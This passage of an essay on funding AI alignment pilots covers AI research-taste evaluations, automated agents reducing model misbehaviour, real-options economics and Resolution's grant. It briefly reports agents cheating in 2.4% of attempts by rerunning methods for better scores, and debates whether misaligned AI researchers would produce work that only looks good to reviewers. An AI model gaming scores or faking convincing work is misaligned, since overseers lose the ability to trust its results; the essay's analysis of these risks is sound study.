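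The reviewers had seen complete papers, so they may have noticed problems that weren't visible in a proposal. To check, Ho and colleagues asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved about 65% of the ones the researchers called unsound. These labels are also researchers' opinions, not measures of how the work turned out, and a sound experiment can belong to an agenda that fails.

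### Designing experiments and choosing problems

AI models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development, each with a score to improve. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025.

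Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar contrast in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) is only weak evidence that models can tell early which research directions are promising. It compared proposals that models wrote from the research literature as of 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions fairly well but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test mainly measures resemblance to what researchers did next, so a model that copies the fashion in its field will get the broad directions right whether or not they are promising.

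This suggests that funders can already use AI to improve a pilot by choosing better experiments. Deciding which agenda to pilot is more like choosing a research question, and there is much weaker evidence that AI can help with that.

### When trying an idea costs a few dollars

If an idea is easy enough to test, nobody needs to predict whether it will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

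Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of the ten failures for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. The agent received a score based on three to five benchmarks, shared the result with the other agents, and tried again. The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate set of conversational audits, these methods did better than no treatment in nearly all cases.

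For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest wasn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest score favours methods that got lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about one point, the top-scoring method would look about 2.6 points better than it was. The unseen benchmark and the audits are therefore better evidence than the original scores.

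Cost may matter more to a funder than who won. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, or $6 per method, before computing costs. The human researchers cost $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't help. For problems like these, a funder that can pay to try every proposal has little reason to spend long choosing the best one.

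People still have to choose what to measure, and the choice matters because the agents' improvements didn't generalise when they optimised for only one benchmark. The winning methods also made all ten models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Those drops were within the margin of error, so they passed the check for lost abilities. The agents tried to cheat in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a better score.

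The approach may also work on larger systems. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The study's later title describes its findings more fairly, because it replaced "reliably" with a reference to "well-characterized" failures.

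### Research with no number to improve

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, describes problems of this kind as "number-go-up" tasks, a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Anyone can check the result of such a task, so people can delegate it even to an AI they don't fully trust. Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research treats conceptual work as much harder to evaluate, because neither an experiment nor a proof can settle whether it is right. Ordinary experimental science lies somewhere in between, since people have to interpret the results but have a lot of practice at it.

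Experimental work can also be hard to judge early. frmsaul points out that it is hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Researchers can measure precisely how much a technique reduces deception in a small model and still have to argue about what that implies for a near-transformative one.

Cheap pilots help less with that argument than their price suggests, because even a free pilot is worthless if its result is too weak to change the decision. If the metric captures very little of the agenda's worth, the funder could run 150 free pilots and still never have a reason to scale up.

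The number of results could also distort a funder's choices. If ten agendas had good benchmarks and ten did not, AI agents could produce 1,500 results for the first ten within a week and perhaps none for the others. A funder who scales up whatever has encouraging results would then spend everything on the first group. But the lack of results would not be evidence against the second group, because good and bad agendas there would both have produced none. Wentworth worried that researchers choose problems where progress is easy to see, and AI agents make this bias much stronger by producing many more results on those problems.

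Chen and colleagues expect related trouble with failures that don't yet have benchmarks. Some are new, and others have seemed too mild in weak models to be worth measuring but could become dangerous later. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days. Each test would then take so long that an agent could try only a few ideas in the time it now takes to try hundreds.

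### Judging ideas by their mistakes

A funder may need a different standard for conceptual work. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Adam Shimi argues that nobody should expect a correct solution to alignment this early, and that progress often comes from ideas that turn out to be wrong. On this view, a good early idea is one whose failure teaches people something about the problem.

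Debate is a fairly good example. Barnes's team failed to make it reliable, but they discovered obfuscated arguments, which gave other researchers a specific obstacle to work on and a reason to look for it in other oversight methods. Judging the project only by whether debate worked would have missed most of what it produced.

Most weak ideas look much the same at the start. They are vague, they rest on doubtful assumptions, and a critic can find several things wrong with each. It is hard to tell whether an idea's failure will be instructive, at least until someone has worked on it long enough to find the mistake.

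Suppose five out of 100 early ideas would fail instructively, and experts can tell correctly whether an idea is one of them 62% of the time. That is roughly the accuracy that TASTE's 53% agreement implies for pairs of proposals. The experts would shortlist about 39 ideas, including three of the five, so the share of instructive ideas would rise only from 5% to 8%.

The standard works better after a pilot than before one, although a team can nearly always name some lesson from a failed pilot. A funder could instead ask whether the pilot has led researchers outside the team to change their plans. Barnes's result would pass this test, since later theoretical work on debate tried to solve the problem it exposed. But such evidence can be slow to appear, since even Irving took several years to understand the result fully.

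## If a pilot reveals little, is it still worth funding?

Many alignment pilots will probably reveal little about whether an agenda will eventually work. Such a pilot could still have option value if it leaves the funder better placed to act on news from elsewhere. Similarly, someone who buys a share option learns nothing from buying it, but the option is valuable because its holder can act on later news from the market on better terms than other people can.

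### News that arrives anyway

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much work a project will take, and only doing the work removes it. The other kind comes from events that happen whether or not anyone invests, such as changes in prices or regulations.

If a firm can learn about a project only by working on it, the firm gains nothing by waiting. As in the earlier two-stage example, a project that would lose money on average if the firm had to finish it can still be worth starting, because the firm can stop after bad news.

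News from outside a project can make waiting the better choice. Suppose a project is worth $3.20 and costs $3 today, but will soon cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. A firm that invests today gains 20 cents, while one that waits and invests only if the cost falls gains 60 cents on average.

Pindyck applied this to American nuclear power plants in 1982, three years after the Three Mile Island accident. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 once built and was expected to cost $1,435. Technical uncertainty alone was no reason not to build. But regulations kept changing unpredictably, and under the higher of Pindyck's two estimates of this outside uncertainty, a plant was worth starting only if it was expected to cost less than about $900 per kilowatt. It would even have made sense to stop work on plants that were 40% complete.

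Pindyck thought technical uncertainty matters far more in research. Alignment research may be an exception, because much of the evidence about an agenda will come from more capable models that arrive whether or not anyone funds that agenda. So his argument seems to favour waiting.

However, a firm in Pindyck's model can start later on much the same terms. Levinthal (2017), in *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries*, points out that real options depend on the opposite assumption, that what an organisation can do later depends on what it did earlier. Otherwise, everyone could just react to the news, and nobody would need an early stake. For example, Corning's work on ceramics left it well placed to enter fibre optics, though it may not have planned this. Koussis, Martzoukos and Trigeorgis (2007), in *Product development with value-enhancing options*, similarly find that early steps are worth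 more when they make later ones cheaper or more effective.

### A pilot that reveals nothing

Take the earlier agenda with a 10% chance of being worth 100 and a scale-up cost of 15. Suppose a pilot costs 1 and reveals nothing, but outside news will later show for certain whether the agenda works. A funder who has paid for the pilot has a team ready when the news comes, so the agenda is worth

0.10 × (100 − 15) − 1 = 7.5.

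Without the pilot, the scale-up has to start from nothing. If the late start means that success is worth only 60, the agenda is worth

0.10 × (60 − 15) = 4.5.

The funder therefore gains 3 from the pilot, even though the pilot revealed nothing. This is almost as much as the 3.1 the funder gained in the earlier example, where the pilot was right 80% of the time and there was no outside news.

As long as a late start would still be worthwhile, the gain from seeding an agenda like this is

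(chance of success × value lost by starting late) − cost of the pilot.

Here that is 0.10 × 40 − 1. The pilot repays its cost only if a late start would lose more than 10 of the 100. The result also depends heavily on when the news comes:

| When the outside news comes | With a pilot | Without a pilot | Gain from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enough for a late start to be just as good | 7.5 | 8.5 | −1 |
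| When a late start would yield 60 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Too late to start from nothing, but in time for a team that is ready | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Too late for anyone to scale up | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, the funder has to decide without the news and shouldn't pay 15 for an expected return of 10, so the cost of the pilot is lost.

A funder won't know in advance which row applies. If the only possibilities are a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, the pilot is worth funding when the gain is more than 25% likely. The news also has to be fairly reliable. If it is right 80% of the time, the gain in the second row falls from 3 to 2.2. If it is right only 60% of the time, the funder should never scale up, so the pilot is wasted.

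So a pilot can have option value even if its results don't show whether the research is promising. In that case, its supporters have to show that starting late would be a serious disadvantage and that information good enough to act on will arrive in time.

### What a late start would lose

Building a team can take years. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes the history of Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. In August 2023, Timaeus received $143,000 through Manifund, a platform for small grants, for a project it expected to take six months. It later received larger grants, and in June 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

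Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160 million, compares that with the roughly $600,000 the group raised in 2023, and calculates a 53-fold return. That return measures money raised, not progress on alignment. Manifund also funded Timaeus itself, and the grant was perhaps the most successful of its year by this measure.

Still, the case fits the second or third row of the table quite well. Resolution's founders argue that a large programme makes sense now because AI models have become good enough to run experiments and do research mathematics. Timaeus would have learned of that progress without doing any research, but by then it had people with the experience to act on it.

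Funders can make grants much faster than researchers can gain experience. Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution's founders say the available money is hard to spend partly because there are too few experienced researchers to start new teams. They don't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so someone else will have to train those people.

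Some research also has to happen in a fixed order. In a 2022 discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter gave this as a reason to do alignment research before AI can do most of it. Suppose an agenda needs four steps, each taking six months however many people work on it. If the outside news comes 18 months before the first near-transformative system, a team starting then will finish only three steps in time, while a team whose pilot has completed the first step can finish all four.

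These reasons get weaker as the deadline approaches. A 2014 Global Priorities Project analysis of when to work on risks to humanity's survival recommended putting more effort over the next decade into building skills, growing the field and setting its direction. That decade has passed, and if near-transformative systems arrive in 2027, someone who starts training now may not be ready in time. The analysis also listed nearsightedness as a reason to wait, since people who work on a problem long in advance may misjudge what it will look like.

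### Leaving unfinished work for AI researchers

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that an agenda can be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it themselves. AI systems may take over alignment research before long, and people could ask them to complete a half-finished agenda. Without one, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study.

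Nesov thinks this applies particularly to theoretical subjects such as decision theory, which might take people decades to make practical. The argument matters less for interpretability, which can be useful sooner. It also works even if there is no chance that near-transformative systems are far off.

One reader estimated that short timelines make this kind of research about ten times less useful, because the same people could be working on current models or on policy. In the example, if an unfinished agenda adds 4 to the value of success instead of 40, the pilot loses 0.6. The reader also worried that a mistaken agenda could mislead AI researchers, and that people who already do theoretical work have an obvious motive to believe Nesov's argument.

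Others doubted that anyone would use the agendas. AI companies may spend most of their computing power on their own priorities, so an agenda that their leaders don't respect might never get any computing power. One reader replied that companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, so outside researchers could do the work themselves. That was a reasonable answer in 2025, but it is weaker if companies keep their best models private for longer, as Resolution's founders now expect.

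A third problem is that the AI researchers may themselves be misaligned, in which case good instructions won't make their work safe. People would have to check it, and experts in the 2022 discussion disagreed sharply about whether they could. One side argued that vastly more proposals look good than are good, so an AI trained to please reviewers will mostly produce proposals that only look good. The other side replied that this would apply to human researchers too, and thought that with a long review and well-informed critics, doing good work soon becomes easier than faking it.

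This dispute may provide a better reason to fund early research than Nesov's. If people can check AI's alignment work only when they are good at alignment themselves, pilots that train people to judge that work well are valuable even if nobody uses their results.

The argument also affects what a pilot should produce. A pilot meant for AI researchers should state the problem clearly, explain what would count as a solution, and record which approaches have failed and why. One reader suggested leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

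### Evidence that alignment is hard

A pilot's result could also affect whether companies or governments should slow AI down. In the 2022 discussion, a commenter suggested that alignment might be unsolvable. If so, finding out early could help people respond better, for example by avoiding dangerous kinds of AI altogether.

A single failed pilot provides little evidence about whether alignment is extremely hard, but many might provide more. Suppose a typical pilot fails 95% of the time if alignment is extremely hard and 80% of the time if it isn't. One failure has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Ten independent failures have a combined ratio of about 5.6, which would raise a 50% chance that alignment is extremely hard to 85%. If the pilots share the same weaknesses, though, the combined ratio would be much lower. Teams would also have to report their failures for anyone to count them,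 and they often don't.

The evidence would also have to persuade people who don't want to believe it. An AI company could reply that ten small teams with little computing power were bound to fail. A specific obstacle that its own staff could reproduce would be harder to dismiss. So a funder who wants this kind of evidence should probably look for pilots that try to break a method rather than show progress.

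Finding an obstacle could be the most valuable result of a pilot, because it would inform a much larger decision than whether to scale up. Its value is also the hardest to quantify. A funder would have to estimate how likely a pilot is to find an obstacle, how likely anyone is to act on it, and how much a delay would help.

### Help for other agendas, and lottery tickets

What researchers learn from one agenda can be useful in another. Suppose a pilot that costs 1 reveals an obstacle that would also defeat four other agendas, and the funder was about to pay 15 to scale up each of them. The funder can save 60, even if it never intended to scale up the agenda it piloted.

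Resolution's founders expect many exchanges of this kind. Debate, for instance, is useless if honest debate is stable in theory but ordinary training never produces it. Researchers who study how neural networks learn might be able to tell debate researchers whether training will produce it. The founders give these exchanges as a reason to put several agendas in one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have few chances to learn from each other.

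Finally, a pilot may be worth funding for its own results. If a pilot that costs 1 has a 2% chance of producing something worth 100, its expected value is 2, twice its cost. This argument applies only if the project could succeed at its present size. If an agenda can't help anyone until somebody scales it up, the case for funding its pilot has to rest on one of the other arguments.

### The case against

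These arguments are easy to make for almost any project, since even a pilot that achieves nothing has probably trained someone. A funder has to compare the pilot with the best alternative.

That comparison may soon depend less on money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reported that a further $40 billion a year could depend on two AI companies' stock-market listings. If even part of that money reaches alignment research, experienced researchers will be much scarcer than grants.

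Levinthal explains that an investment of money only has to earn more than the money costs, but experts' time should go to its best available use. In the example, seeding gains 3, so if the same researchers could gain 5 on another project, the pilot would be a mistake even if the money were free.

Seeded projects also acquire people who want them to continue. Suppose that after bad outside news, the funder sometimes scales up the agenda anyway because the existing team argues for it. The gain of 3 disappears if this happens more than about 22% of the time. A team may find outside news harder to explain away than its own disappointing results.

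A project that isn't scaled up can still continue at a low level for years. Since 1948 the manufacturer 3M has let staff spend 15% of their time on their own ideas. Levinthal warns that policies like this can produce "living dead" projects, which neither succeed nor end. Each costs little but occupies people who could be doing something else.

Adner and Levinthal think loosely controlled exploration of this kind can still be worthwhile, as long as nobody confuses it with a set of options. For an alignment funder, that could mean a fixed budget for training people and trying strange ideas. The funder wouldn't have to claim that each grant might lead to a scale-up, and the size of the budget would limit losses.

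A newer objection is that AI may soon be able to redo the pilot's work cheaply. AI agents already test methods for reducing misbehaviour for about $6 each in model fees. If they could rebuild in a few weeks everything a pilot would have produced, starting late would be nearly as good as starting early, and the funder's situation would be the one in the first row of the table. This is also a problem for Nesov's argument, because AI researchers that can complete an agenda from a rough sketch may not need the sketch.

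The objection is strongest for code, experiments and summaries of existing work, and weaker for anything that takes time to accumulate. One of Nesov's readers observed that much research on ageing consists of following slow changes for years, which a clever AI can't do in retrospect. The closest equivalent in alignment may be repeating the same tests on each generation of models before companies retire the old ones. Human judgement also takes years to develop, and Resolution's founders think AI's judgement is still well behind that of the best researchers.

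### Resolution's funding plan

When Resolution launched in 2026, its founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million initially. They would prepare to raise at least ten times as much if they could show they were successfully exploring many lines of research at once. The plan looks like a very large pilot followed by a scale-up of a billion dollars or more.

The actual grant was slightly larger. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Neither condition concerns what the research finds, so they partly protect Coefficient Giving if Resolution can't use the money, but not if its agendas turn out to be bad.

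The next stage would depend partly on results, since Resolution plans to look for larger sums once it has shown that partly automated theoretical and experimental research can succeed. A funder might be able to judge that within a year or two by checking whether people and AI systems working together produce correct proofs and informative experiments at a good rate. But this would be evidence about the research method, which could be excellent even if every agenda failed on a near-transformative system.

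Resolution's plan relies less on an early signal of which agenda will work than on pursuing several long shots at once, in the hope that one succeeds or that partial successes in different agendas fit together. Its founders say that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed, and that all of their bets could fail. The plan also depends on readiness, since they want a team, secure computing and research software in place before AI can do much more of the work. They aim for 40 to 80 staff within two years.

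The other main justification for funding a pilot is that it may produce evidence of difficulty. The founders hope to succeed, but if they find only obstacles, they want to be free to say so publicly. They give "We might need to yell" as one reason for staying outside the AI companies.

This is a sensible position for a research organisation, but it makes the first stage hard to treat as an option. Progress would be a reason to expand, and obstacles would count as a useful result. Resolution has not said what finding would lead it to close a research area or return money. Its founders acknowledge that the plan also draws on the same small group of experienced researchers as everyone else. They have set aside a small part of the grant for work outside Resolution and say they will encourage funders to support smaller groups.

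Before paying for a billion-dollar stage, a funder could reasonably ask Resolution to predict, for each agenda, what the next generation of models will show, and to say which results would make it move its researchers to something else.
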